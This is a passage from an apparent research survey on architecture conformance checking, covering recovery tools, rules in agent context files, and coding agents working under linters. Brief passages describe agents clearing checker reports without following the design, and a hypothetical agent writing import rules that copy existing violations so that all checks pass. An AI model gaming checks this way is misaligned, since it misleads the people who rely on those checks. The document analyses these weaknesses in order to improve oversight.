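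In the shop, `storage` would fail in isolation because `storage/billing` imports `service/billing`. But a test of `web` has to load `service`, which needs `storage`. This makes `storage/orders` available, so the forbidden connection from `web/admin` works and the test passes. Isolation therefore enforces relaxed layering but not strict layering. To catch the connection, the team could test `web` with a simple substitute for `service` that needs no storage code. The import through the settings file would then fail too, as long as a test opens the admin page.

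Tests can find only the connections they exercise, and the test setup can hide some of those. The SQL string in `storage/billing` would fail against a database that contained only the billing tables, but it would pass against a full copy of the shop's database.

### Traces of the running system

Teams can instead record which parts of a system call each other while it runs, and compare the result with the intended architecture. *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019) compares this approach with static analysis. Static call graphs are often incomplete for frameworks such as Spring and Rails. A recording contains only calls that have happened, so it has no false connections, and it works with every feature of the language. But it misses code that the tests don't run, requires a program that builds and runs, and slows the tests down.

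A recording of the shop's admin page would show the call from `web/admin` to `storage/orders`, however the page loaded the module. If the call were missing from the recording, it might be only because nobody opened the page. A recording may also lack a required connection because the test run didn't reach it. If a static tool doesn't find a required connection, the code may actually lack it. Combining the two methods makes sense because a static tool covers code that rarely runs, and a recording covers connections that the tool can't resolve.

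Run-time checks can also test rules that a dependency graph cannot represent. Marmsoler and Petrovska (2019), in *Detecting Architectural Erosion using Runtime Verification*, give the example of a system with so little memory that only one component of a certain type may exist at a time. A developer who doesn't know this may create several, and the mistake would be hard to detect with static analysis. In their method, an architect writes such rules in a formal language, and a tool turns them into code that reports relevant events and a monitor that raises an alarm when the events break a rule. They applied the method to an open-source Java business application and a proprietary C program from the car industry.

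The paper's worked example is also an online shop. Whenever a customer adds an item to the basket, the program must create an item and then set its price and name through the basket. The formal rule requires the price to be set first, but the paper's sample code sets the name first. A monitor that followed the rule exactly would report a violation, even though the finished item would be the same. Precise rules about behaviour can easily prescribe unnecessary details such as this order.

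For systems that run on many machines, a checker can compare the written architecture with what is deployed. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (Mamatin and Salov, 2026) presents Archer, a checker of this kind for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications on a cluster of machines. Developers describe the intended deployment in a small modelling language, and Archer reports where the live cluster differs from that description, such as a missing program or a changed number of copies. It does not block or repair anything. This kind of check finds changes made directly in the cluster, which never appear in the source code.

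Mamatin and Salov tested Archer on three small example applications by deliberately introducing differences between the model and the cluster. Archer reported 55 of 60 differences and raised one false alarm. They chose the differences to exercise Archer's existing checks, so the result is weak evidence of how many unplanned changes it would find in a production system. Archer also does not check some kinds of configuration, including access permissions and rules about which programs may communicate over the network. The tests did not include these, so the omissions did not lower the score.

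Archer reads a running system, but it infers links from labels and port numbers in the cluster's configuration instead of recording calls. If a shop's web program started querying the billing database directly, with no change to the deployment, Archer would report nothing. Mamatin and Salov describe another tool, µTOM, that combines deployment files with a graph of observed interactions, so it could include such a connection. But µTOM only reconstructs an architecture and doesn't keep an editable model in sync with the cluster. It can also mistake a database for an ordinary service if the team built the database from a custom image.

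## Can the architecture be recovered from the code alone?

Some teams have no intended design to check against, perhaps because nobody wrote it down or because a coding agent built the system from a list of features. An architecture recovery tool can still group the files into larger parts, which a person can compare with the structure they wanted. The grouping depends heavily on the tool's criteria for putting two files together.

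### Grouping by dependencies

Bunch, a tool from the late 1990s, treats recovery as an optimisation problem. It looks for a grouping that keeps most dependencies inside the groups. For each group *i*, let *μᵢ* be the number of dependencies inside it and *εᵢ* the number that cross its border in either direction. The score of a grouping is the sum over all its groups:

score = Σ 2*μᵢ* / (2*μᵢ* + *εᵢ*)

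A group with no internal dependencies adds 0, and a group with only internal ones adds 1. The table applies this to the seven-module shop, leaving out `audit/log` because it has no dependencies:

| Grouping | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By layer: `web`, `service`, `storage` | 0 + 4/9 + 0 | 0.44 |
| Everything in one group | 16/16 | 1.00 |
| By business area: orders, billing (with `web/admin`) | 4/7 + 6/9 | 1.24 |
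| The best of all 203 possible groupings | 2/5 + 2/4 + 4/7 | 1.47 |

The team's own design scores worse than leaving the code undivided. Layers score badly under this formula because modules in one layer mostly use modules in other layers. For example, a page calls the business rules, not another page. Bunch would therefore favour dividing the code by business area, which the designers did not choose.

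The best grouping puts `web/orders` with `service/orders`, `service/billing` with `storage/billing`, and `web/admin` with `storage/orders`. The last two are together only because of the import between them, which strict layering forbids.

Bunch might not find this grouping, because it can't try every grouping in a real system. Even 15 modules allow more than a billion. Bunch can instead start from one grouping and keep moving modules as long as the score rises. If it reached the grouping of the shop's modules by business area, it could stop there, since no single move improves the score.

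In *Bunch*, Mancoridis, Mitchell and colleagues describe how they extended the tool of that name after feedback from users. The addition they consider most important lets designers enter what they already know about the structure. In their case study, the extended tool also exposed a design flaw in a medium-sized program.

### Grouping by patterns and vocabulary

ACDC (Algorithm for Comprehension-Driven Clustering) looks for patterns that people often use when they divide a large system by hand. *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies* (Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues, 2015) describes its main pattern, the subgraph dominator. One module dominates another if every path of dependencies to the second passes through the first. ACDC groups a dominating module with the modules it dominates. In the shop, only `service/billing` imports `storage/billing`,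 so ACDC groups the two under this pattern.

According to slides from York University (2009), such patterns usually cover at least half of a large system. ACDC then adds each remaining file to the group it has the most connections with. It can also name a group after the pattern that produced it, which makes the result easier to read than a numbered list.

ARC (Architecture Recovery using Concerns) groups files by the words in their code rather than by their dependencies. It treats each file as a document and uses a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, to group files with similar topics. In the shop, files that mention invoices and payments would probably end up together, even if they were in different layers and didn't import each other. The method depends on developers choosing meaningful names.

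These methods always return some grouping, even for code with no sensible structure. *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* (2019) argues that a recovered structure counts as an architecture only if it also reveals a reason for the structure. Names such as "payments" hint at the reason but don't explain why the team separated payments from orders.

### Measuring the distance from an expert's answer

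Researchers usually evaluate a recovery tool by comparing its groups with a decomposition made or confirmed by someone who knows the system. The most common measure is MoJoFM. Let *A* be the recovered grouping, *B* the expert's, and mno(*A*, *B*) the smallest number of steps that turn *A* into *B*, where a step either moves one file or joins two groups. Then

MoJoFM = (1 − mno(*A*, *B*) / max mno(∀*A*, *B*)) × 100%

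The denominator is the number of steps needed from the worst possible grouping, so that grouping scores 0% and a perfect match scores 100%.

If the shop's architect supplies the three layers as the correct answer, the grouping by business area scores 0%, because turning it into the layers takes four moves, the most that any grouping of the six modules needs. If the architect had supplied the two business areas instead, the same grouping would score 100%.

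This measure penalises joins lightly. A tool that put each of the six modules in its own group would score 25% despite having grouped nothing, because three joins would produce the layers. In large systems, this favours tools that return many small groups.

### Comparisons of the older methods

*A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques* (Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic, 2013) tested recovery techniques on eight open-source systems whose architectures had already been reconstructed and carefully verified. ACDC and ARC generally did best, but their accuracy still left much room for improvement.

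Two years later, Lutellier and colleagues tested the same techniques on five systems, including the browser Chromium with 9.7 million lines of code. These are the MoJoFM scores of the three methods described above:

| System | ACDC | Bunch | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash (command shell) | 59% | 58% | 40% |
| ITK (image processing) | 56% | 62% | 59% |
| Chromium (browser) | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| ArchStudio (design tool) | 77% | 62% | 62% |
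| Hadoop (data processing) | 41% | 40% | 49% |

The Bunch column shows results for the more thorough of Bunch's two search methods, which had not finished with Chromium after 24 hours. All the scores are biased upward because Lutellier and colleagues reported only the best result for each tool. They ran ACDC and Bunch five times, and for ARC they tried many settings, with numbers of groups based on the experts' answers. A team without those answers cannot choose its settings this way.

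ACDC's 70% for Chromium is also less impressive than it looks. The tool returned more than 2,000 groups, while the developers' decomposition had 67. Only 22% of the developers' parts overlapped by more than half with any recovered group. The researchers showed an ACDC result to a Chromium developer, who said that most of the groups made no sense and suggested starting from the way the project organised its modules.

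The study recovered architectures more accurately from the functions and variables each file uses than from the files it includes, with MoJoFM 7% higher on average. In Bash, the include lines showed only 4 dependencies between the main source files, while the more accurate method found 1,035. Missed dependencies therefore affect recovery as well as rule checking.

### Language models that regroup files

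*Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* (2023) introduced SARIF, which recovers architecture by combining dependencies, text and folder structure, without a language model. Newer tools use language models to judge what files are for. *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SemRef, which corrects the output of tools like SARIF.

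SemRef first has a language model summarise every file, split groups that mix several purposes, and merge single files that belong together. It then looks for files with stronger dependencies on another group than on their own. If it started from the shop's three layers, `web/admin` would be such a file, because it imports from `service` and `storage` but not from `web`. A method based only on dependencies might move it, but SemRef first has the model compare the summaries, so `web/admin` can stay with the other pages. Finally, SemRef arranges the groups in a hierarchy and repeats the corrections until nothing changes.

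Zhang and colleagues ran ten recovery tools on nine systems and passed all 90 results through SemRef, using the small 2024 model GPT-4o-mini. The average MoJoFM rose from 39% to 67%. The best combination was SARIF with SemRef:

| System | Best of the ten tools alone, MoJoFM | SARIF with SemRef, MoJoFM | Closely matched parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchStudio | 73% | 84% | 46% |
| Bash | 76% | 82% | 26% |
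| Chromium | 63% | 79% | 24% |
| Harmony Distributed Camera | 89% | 92% | 33% |
| Harmony Drivers Framework | 59% | 68% | 29% |
| Hadoop | 54% | 69% | 41% |
| ITK | 76% | 89% | 19% |
| Libxml2 | 53% | 74% | 41% |
| OODT | 50% | 61% | 51% |

The last column gives the proportion of similar groups. Two groups count as similar if the files they have in common make up about two thirds of the larger one. Even the best method got most parts of most systems noticeably wrong, but the improvement over older tools is large and consistent. Refining the results for Chromium would have cost only $2.72 at January 2025 prices. Stronger models mostly did better than GPT-4o-mini, so current models may well score higher.

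The test favors SemRef because the researchers compared the expert's flat list with whichever level of SemRef's hierarchy had the closest number of groups. Choosing that level again requires knowing the answer. The average was 63% with the lowest level and 57% with the top level. The model may also have seen some of the answers during training, since six of the nine decompositions were public by then. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between projects on four of their five measures, which suggests that any such exposure had little effect.

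Scores from different studies are hard to compare. ACDC scored 70% on Chromium in 2015 but only 48% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same version of the browser, using a different dependency extractor and counting more than twice as many files.

*Embedding Software Intent* (He, Huai and colleagues, 2025) presents ClassLAR, a tool that needs even less information. It reads only the full names of Java classes, such as `shop.billing.Invoice`. A language model turns each name into a list of numbers, so that names with related meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm uses these numbers to group the classes. The tool then merges single-class groups into larger ones and reunites packages that the algorithm split.

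He and colleagues tested ClassLAR on 20 projects whose developers had declared their modules in Java's module system, and used those declarations as the correct answer. ClassLAR scored 86% on a2a, another measure of how many steps separate two groupings, and the next-best tool, SARIF, scored 74%. The researchers had to withhold file paths from SARIF because the paths would have revealed the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues note that even poor results typically score above 70% on a2a. For the Java Development Kit, ClassLAR produced 324 modules where the developers had declared 69.

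ClassLAR uses only names, and giving it the full source code made its results worse on every measure. Names are evidently a good guide to how developers want their code organised. But without the code, ClassLAR cannot detect when a class does something its name doesn't suggest. If an agent puts discount calculations in a class called `AdminPage`, ClassLAR will still treat it as a page.

### Language models that describe a system

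Other tools produce diagrams or documents instead of lists of files. In *ArchAgent*, Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026) had 30 senior engineers compare generated diagrams of eight large open-source projects with the published ones. The engineers marked each layer, box and arrow as right or wrong and added what was missing. ArchAgent's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.966, against 0.860 for the popular tool DeepWiki. However, ArchAgent reads a project's documentation as well as its code, so part of this success may come from what people had already written about the design.

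*LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) reports much poorer results from 340 repositories. People rated diagrams for 22 of them. The best approach, a specialised agent, produced accurate diagrams in 18% of cases and inaccurate ones in 41%, with the rest in between. Claude Code, a general coding agent, produced no fully accurate diagram and often filled its diagrams with code-level detail. The models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. The reference diagrams are also doubtful. They come from a collection in which 75% of diagrams were never updated, so a generated diagram could be marked wrong for showing the code as it is now.

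*Code2UML* (2026) reports a relationship precision of 0.858 for diagrams made with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This figure measures whether the arrows connect elements that the diagram declares, so a diagram can score well and still show dependencies that the code does not have.

In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had language models write a statement of purpose, requirements and an architecture document for each of 10,764 repositories. The models worked from a dependency graph and files such as the README, not from the full source. An AI judge rated the documents for a sample of 1,000 repositories as clear and consistent but less reliably correct. The architecture documents got the lowest ratings, between 2.7 and 3.3 out of 5.

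A coding agent then rebuilt 29 Python libraries without seeing the original code. It always received the statement of purpose, 30% of the tests, and a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests import. In half of the runs it also received the recovered requirements and architecture. These brought its choice of modules closer to the original, raising the F1 score from 0.54 to 0.63 for modules that the list didn't already name. The share of hidden tests passed rose from 33.7% to 35.8%, which could be chance. The recovered documents therefore contained information about structure that the tests lacked.

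### When experts disagree

Nearly all these scores assume that each system has one correct decomposition. Lutellier and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree and that a system can have several valid architectures. Partly for this reason, they used four measures, including a version of Bunch's score, which can be calculated without an expert's decomposition. This version adds up the groups' scores, so it favours decompositions with many groups. Dividing the total by the number of groups favours those with few groups instead, since a single group containing everything then gets a perfect 1.

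Checking more than one expert's answer would be better, but it takes a long time. Reconstructing and verifying a reference architecture took an average of 107 hours for systems of 70,000 to 280,000 lines, and the one for Chromium took two years of meetings and emails with its developers.

In Bash, for example, the reference decomposition has a part called "general", which SemRef divided among several groups, including one for running commands and one for handling file paths. This lowered SemRef's score, but Zhang and colleagues defend the division because these modules have distinct and important functions. Either decomposition could help a newcomer. Sas and colleagues go further and state that code does not determine a unique architecture, and that nobody can recover the original intent from the code.

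### What a team can do with a recovered structure

Recovery is more reliable when it compares a system with earlier versions of itself. *Uncovering Architectural Design Decisions* (2017) describes ARCADE, a set of tools that runs ACDC and ARC on successive versions of a system and measures how much the groups have changed. A team could do this after each month of agents' work and read the code where the groups changed most. Some of the change may come from the tool, because ACDC and Bunch can give different results from one run to the next on the same input. Running the tool several times on one version shows how much variation to ignore.

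A recovered structure can also raise useful questions. If a map of the shop shows `web/admin` next to `storage/orders`, someone who expected layers will ask why. *CIAO* (De Luca, 2026) describes a tool of the same name. Developers generally found the documents it produced valuable and broadly accurate, though weaker on diagrams and on how the system is deployed.

But a team cannot establish conformance by comparing code with a structure recovered from that code. Suppose the shop's team adopted the highest-scoring grouping as its official architecture and wrote rules for the dependencies between groups. The import from `web/admin` to `storage/orders`, which violates the intended design, would then lie inside a group, where no rule applies, and the check would pass.

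The intended design has to come from outside the code. A person can draw it and compare it with the code in a reflexion model, or a tool can look for it in other records. *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (2026) takes the second approach, deriving architecture diagrams from a company's old work items, the tickets that describe what to build. This keeps the faults of eroded code out of the baseline. But old tickets may describe a design the team has since abandoned, so somebody who knows what the team wants now must still approve the diagrams.

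## Do the written rules describe the code they govern?

Many teams that work with coding agents already write down part of their intended architecture in context files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent loads at the start of every session. A team could turn the dependency rules in these files into conformance checks, but Ghimire and Damian found that the code in the open-source projects they studied already violated almost one in five of these rules on the day they were written.

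### From sentences to checks

The study started from a public collection of 36,710 GitHub projects that contain real software rather than tutorials or homework. A keyword search of their context files found 1,645 sentences that might state a dependency rule, for example because "never" or "only" appeared close to "import". Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, picked out the actual rules and rewrote each one as a structured list of the folders it covers, any exempt folders, and the folders or outside libraries that the covered code may not import. The model also received each project's folder list so it could match a phrase such as "the GUI" to a path. Ghimire reviewed every structured rule and corrected or rejected it where necessary.

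Only 357 of the sentences stated a dependency rule, and a program could check only 176 of those. Many of the others named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder. Some sentences contained several rules. After splitting these and removing duplicates, Ghimire and Damian had 184 rules from 115 projects. Of these, 126 restrict imports between parts of a project and 58 restrict the use of an outside library.

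An ordinary program, not the language model, checked whether the code obeyed the rules. It compared the import statements in the source files, excluding tests and examples, with the structured rules. It checked the code as it stood on the day each rule first appeared, and again in the latest version in the data, from early 2026.

### Broken on the first day

On the first day, the program reported violations of 51 rules. Human review confirmed violations of 33, or 18% of all the rules. In 15 of the 18 false alarms, the structured form didn't match the original sentence or lacked an exception that the project had stated. Ghimire's first review had missed these mistakes, and they were found only when somebody looked at the violations. A team that converts its context file into checks can probably expect some of the first failures to be translation errors.

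The program also missed violations in 5 of the 40 seemingly intact rules that Ghimire reviewed. If the same proportion applies to all 129 rules that seemed to hold throughout, about 16 more were broken, which would raise the total to roughly a quarter. The sample is too small for a precise estimate.

For 26 of the 33 confirmed rules, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. The code already broke these rules when they were written, so the violations are not erosion. Only four rules held at first and failed the program's check later.

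The same context files are much more accurate about where code is located. They name 41,090 folders and files, and Ghimire and Damian estimate that only 2.2% of these paths are wrong. When somebody moved or deleted code at a named path, the project corrected or removed the reference in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent gets an error when it tries to open a missing folder, whereas a false import rule causes no error unless somebody checks it.

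### Present rules and future targets

Some of the violated rules describe an architecture that the team is still working towards. These examples from the study give the number of offending imports on the rule's first day and in the latest version:

| Rule, shortened | First day | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import MUI (a user-interface library); we are actively removing it | 132 | 74 |
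| No dependencies on the legacy folder `pkg/og/`, which is being phased out | 21 | 21 |
| Do not import `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| `hopsworks_common` must not import `hsfs` or `hsml` | 127 | 124 |
| `io` only depends on `core` | 0 | 0 |

The last rule describes the current code, which has no forbidden imports, so any violation is new. The MUI rule sets a target for a migration that started with 132 forbidden imports and should end with none. A check that demands zero violations will fail until the migration is complete, so the team needs a baseline for the old imports and should also track whether their number falls.

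Ghimire and Damian call most of the broken rules aspirational, but cautiously, because few of the files mark a rule as a goal. Migrations could explain why the code violated 24% of the rules about outside libraries from the start and only 15% of those about internal boundaries. But whoever wrote a rule like the one on `encoding/json` may have believed that the code already complied. By the end of the study, 50 of the 51 rules with reported first-day violations still had violations. This is weak evidence about whether the migrations will succeed, because the study followed the typical project for only 67 days, and the MUI rule counts as broken even though the team had removed 58 imports.

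An agent gets contradictory information when a rule states a target without labeling it as one. Its instructions forbid an import that it then finds in 107 places in the code. A new colleague would ask which to follow, but nobody has yet tested what agents do. Ghimire and Damian propose an experiment, and in the meantime they advise teams to state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, a file could state that new business code must not import `encoding/json`, that 107 old imports remain, and that nobody should copy them.

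### Do agents break the rules more often?

Ghimire and Damian also looked at 7,480 later commits that changed code covered by a rule. Of these, 1,728 had a visible trace of a coding agent. Human reviewers confirmed that 5 of the agent-assisted commits (0.29%) and 9 of the others (0.16%) added a violation. One of the 5 agent-assisted violations was a direct import of a user-interface library instead of the project's own wrapper.

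The agent-assisted rate is 1.8 times as high, but 14 cases are too few to establish a difference. Within projects, the estimated odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits (95% interval 0.7 to 10.2, *p* = 0.21), which is consistent with anything from slightly lower odds to odds ten times as high. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a reliable answer would take about 54,000 commits.

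Two biases complicate the comparison. Some agents leave no trace, so the other group includes some of their work, which makes the groups look more alike. On the other hand, Robbes and colleagues found that agent-assisted commits are larger, which gives each one more chances to break a rule. A higher violation rate per commit therefore need not mean a higher rate per line. New violations appear to be rare in both groups, and most of the mismatch between rules and code appears to have been there from the start.

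### How seldom teams check

A rule that misdescribes the code can last for years if nobody tests it. Melo, Santos and colleagues surveyed developers for *Perceptions of 395 Developers on Software Architecture's Documentation and Conformance* (2016). In the first round, 31 of 58 respondents said they did no conformance checking. In the last round, more than 85% of 337 respondents agreed that developers rarely use conformance tools, and more than 70% agreed that those who do check conformance usually do so without tools. One respondent said that everyone assumes the code follows the architecture until a violation causes a problem.

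The last survey round went to well-connected GitHub users, and fewer than 8% of those invited replied. The questions also covered practice in general rather than what respondents did themselves. But the interviews in *Software Architecture in Practice* (2023) also led to the conclusion that automated conformance checking is rare. They point to outdated documentation as an obstacle. A project manager said that developers under deadline pressure forget to update the architecture documents, which leaves a tool with nothing reliable to compare the code against.

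Both studies predate the current use of coding agents, and some companies, such as Netflix, now run architecture rules across thousands of repositories. Context files have also given developers a new reason to write rules down. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 2,303 such files, 68% of which covered architecture. But a file that describes the architecture may contain few rules about it. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 instructions for AI programming tools from 83 projects and surveyed 99 practitioners. The practitioners rated architectural constraints highly important, but most of the instructions covered workflow and code formatting.

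In the same survey, 78% of the practitioners said they change their rules to correct the AI's mistakes, usually by adding a new prohibition. That doesn't fit well with the old violations Ghimire and Damian found, though their study covered only import rules and the survey covered all kinds of instructions. Cai and colleagues also examined 160 rule changes. On average, 49% of the affected code and other files followed the rule before the change, and 72% did afterward. Part of the improvement may come from people fixing the code when they updated the rule.

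### When the rule and the code disagree

When a check reports a violation, the team can change the code, the rule, or the map that assigns code to components. In *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation* (2015), Buckley, Ali and colleagues observed how professionals made this choice on five systems at four financial companies. The systems ranged from 38,000 to 2.2 million lines of code. For each one, an architect or senior developer drew the intended architecture and assigned code to its parts, while a tool displayed violations immediately.

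Four to seven months later, the researchers asked what had happened to the violations. None of the five participants had removed more than half of them, two had removed none, and nobody planned to deal with the rest. Three had changed the architectural model, and only one had changed the code, by redirecting a small group of calls to an existing interface.

The participants had reasons for leaving the code alone. One architect wanted all calls between parts of the system to go through interfaces, but the developers objected that this would ruin performance, so the architect added the direct connections to the model. Another accepted some violations because they were widespread and did not harm the architecture's stated goals. That architect wanted to clean up the code but found it hard to get management to pay for the work. A third tried moving a class in the model and found that this would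 create a circular dependency, which explained why the class was in an odd place.

Some reported violations were false. Three participants had assigned code to the wrong component because its name was misleading. In another case, one arrow in a model represented 1,151 forbidden dependencies, and the architect later said that it wasn't a violation.

A team may therefore change the model to correct it or to accept a violation, and the check passes either way. In the performance case, the team made a deliberate trade-off, and the new model describes the system more accurately. When a team changes the model only because a repair would take too much work, the rule no longer records what the team wants. A baseline would have been more accurate in that case because it keeps the rule.

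The low repair rate may also depend on how the violations were reported to developers. Buckley and colleagues describe a study at IBM in which researchers reported violations every four to five months for two years, and the developers removed none. At another company with a formal process for removing violations, the number fell over time. Ghimire and Damian cite a project that ran its check automatically on new code and fixed the violations before each release. These cases involve different companies and systems, but they suggest that reporting violations changes little unless somebody has to act on the reports.

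### Deriving checks from decisions and discussions

Besides context files, some teams keep rules in architecture decision records, short documents that each describe a decision, its context and its consequences. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, had small language models check 980 of these records, from 109 projects, against the code. The best models were more than 90% accurate in a sample that experts checked, but they did worse on decisions that depended on deployment or on knowledge inside the organisation.

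Many decision records have a status, such as "proposed", "accepted" or "rejected", which Su and colleagues extracted where they could. A status helps keep proposals out of a rule set, but it doesn't show whether the team has carried out an accepted decision. Su and colleagues instructed the models to report non-compliance if the code contradicted a decision or showed no trace of it. An accepted migration that nobody had started would therefore count as a violation. A finished migration could also count as one, because by default the models received only the five code excerpts that best matched the record, and the evidence might be elsewhere.

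This method needs a model for every judgement. In *Language Models as Architectural Gatekeepers* (2025), Lucena, Alves and Brunet instead had a model write each test once, so that an ordinary program could then run it without the model. They eventually want to extract rules from code reviews and issue discussions. For this first trial, they had GPT-4o write 30 rules in the style of real discussions, about six small Java projects that each demonstrate a design pattern. Codestral, a model specialised in code, then wrote a test for each rule.

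Of the 30 tests, 29 compiled, 19 passed and 23 checked what the rule required. Lucena and colleagues traced all 11 failures to misreadings of the rule, misuse of the testing library or basic programming mistakes in the tests. Most of the faulty tests needed changes to four lines or fewer. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer simple errors.

Two tests passed but checked something other than their rule. These are more dangerous than the failures because nobody has a reason to look at a passing test. Even a test that seems right can miss violations. One rule forbids a factory, a class that creates objects for other code, from storing the objects it creates. The generated test checks for fields whose type name begins with `Product`. A factory that kept its products in a list would pass, because that field's type is a list. Lucena and colleagues suggest comparing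 the types themselves instead of their names, but that wouldn't catch the list either.

### When the agent drafts the rules

Agents already write some of the rules they work under. About a quarter of the context files in Ghimire and Damian's study first appeared in a commit that showed traces of an agent. Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, generates `structure.md` by default. At OpenAI, a team that writes no code by hand also has agents write its linters.

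Suppose an agent built the seven-module shop, and the team then asks it for import rules. The easiest way to produce rules that pass is to list what the code already does:

```
web      may import  service, storage
service  may import  storage
storage  may import  service
```

All eight imports pass. But the first line lets pages skip the business rules, and the third line allows the upward import from `storage` to `service`. No rule requires `service` to use `audit`, because the code has no such import for the agent to copy. From now on, the check will allow the first two mistakes and fail to detect the missing `audit` import. The agent might write equally bad rules without looking at the code, if it misunderstood the design in the same way when writing the code and the rules.

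People also write rules that don't match their code. Of the 33 rules with confirmed first-day violations, 24 came from commits with no trace of an agent. In three projects, agent-assisted commits added both a rule and some of the code that broke it. Such a violation at least exposes the contradiction, whereas rules copied from the code produce no violations to investigate.

A second AI model is a weak safeguard against such mistakes. Ghimire and Damian cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which errors were strongly correlated, even between models from different companies. They also had Claude label the same items in two separate sessions. The sessions agreed on 94% of the missing paths but on only 84% of the rules with reported first-day violations, where the answer often depends on what the author meant. The researchers therefore used the model to find evidence and left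 the decisions to people.

### What a person must read to approve a rule set

The approver first needs each rule in plain language, with its reason and a note on whether it describes the current code or a target. According to a census of popular GitHub projects that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the instructions for agents give no reason. Without the reason, a person who later sees a violation can't judge whether to change the code or the rule.

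The approver also has to compare the sentence with everything the program will use, including the exceptions and the list of files the rule covers. A second reviewer examined 40 of the structured rules in Ghimire and Damian's study and disagreed with six. Five of the disagreements arose because the review sheet left out two fields, one for exempt targets and one that applied a rule to each neighbouring folder separately.

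Fifteen translation errors survived Ghimire's first review, so reading the rules is not enough. The approver should also run each rule and look at some of the code it reports. If a rule reports nothing, the approver can plant a violation to test whether the check works. To find missing rules, such as the one about `audit`, the approver has to know the intended design and compare the whole set of rules with it.

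Reviewing the rules takes far less reading than reviewing the code. The projects with checkable rules had fewer than two each on average, although the 54 rules that failed the program's last check had 906 offending imports in total. The rules need another review whenever one changes. A pull request that changes both a rule and the code it governs needs particular care, because the new code may pass only under the new rule. Running the old rules on the new code shows the approver which imports the change would newly allow.

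## What happens when coding agents work under the checks?

Coding agents repair far more rule violations when a checker reports them, but they sometimes clear the report without following the design.

### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that has its coding agent, Codex, write all the code of an internal product, including the tests, build scripts and documentation. The team began with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, then seven, and they averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At about 670 lines per pull request, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 new lines a day to keep up. The team made human review optional, and agents now do almost all the reviewing.

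The team instead settled on the architecture early. Each business domain has the same six layers, ordered from data types and configuration to the user interface, and dependencies may run in only one direction through them. Teams often have to make exceptions to their layering rules for services that many layers need, such as login and telemetry (measurements of how the program runs). Here, those services enter each domain through a single interface called Providers.

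Linters that Codex wrote enforce the layers, naming conventions, file size limits and a few other rules. Their error messages include repair instructions, so the agent gets them when it needs them. In the online shop, a message might read "`web/admin` may not import `storage/orders`. Call a function in `service/orders`, or add one." The team first tried one large AGENTS.md file, but it left less room in the agent's context for the task, went out of date and was hard to verify. The current file has about 100 lines and mostly points to other documents. When documentation isn't enough to make agents follow a rule, the team turns the rule into code.

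The linters evidently did not keep the code clean on their own. Agents copied poor patterns already in the repository, and the engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. The engineers then wrote down further principles, for example that agents should use shared helper packages instead of writing their own helpers, a kind of duplication that import checks miss. Agents now regularly search the code for departures from these principles and open pull requests to fix them. A person can review most of these pull requests in under a minute.

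Lopopolo admits that nobody yet knows how the architecture of such a system will hold up over years. The account comes from the company that sells Codex, has no comparison project, and gives no figures on how often agents broke a rule. The repository also had few checks that could block a merge, because the team considers mistakes easy to correct later. The account is good evidence that a small team can build and run a working product this way for five months, but weak evidence that the product's design is sound.

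*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an agent relied on its own audits instead of linters. The agent reworked a core architectural rule across 189 files of a 717,000-line codebase, without human code review or tests that could confirm the result. It repeatedly compared the code with a frozen written specification and corrected the differences it found, making 116 corrections in 17 cycles. The fifth cycle produced only 2 corrections, but the eighth produced 13, so a nearly clean audit did not mean the work was almost finished. Some of the later defects may have come from earlier corrections. Still, a dependency checker gives the same list every time it runs on the same code, which makes progress easier to judge.

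### Feedback from a program

The tool that *ContextCov* describes turns a context file into checks and reports violations to the agent while it works. The experiment used 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Since these problems predate context files, a language model first wrote an AGENTS.md file for each project from its contributor guides, linter settings and build scripts. ContextCov derived 788 checks from these files:

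| Kind of check | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 296 | intercepts commands, such as a call to the wrong package manager |
| Source | 241 | searches the code for forbidden patterns |
| Architectural, deterministic | 158 | tests file locations and the import graph |
| Architectural, semantic | 93 | asks a language model, and only warns |

The checks found 5,435 apparent violations in the existing code. Human reviewers looked at a random sample of 384 and confirmed 82.8%, so about one in six was a false alarm.

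An agent running GPT-5.2 then tried to solve each problem under three conditions. In the first, it had only the written instructions. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 also criticised its patches (proposed changes) based on those instructions. In the third, ContextCov's checks provided the feedback instead. The agent had up to five rounds of correction with either kind of feedback.

| | Instructions only | Model critique | ContextCov |
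|---|---|---|---|
| Patches without violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Average rounds of feedback | none | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Problems solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |

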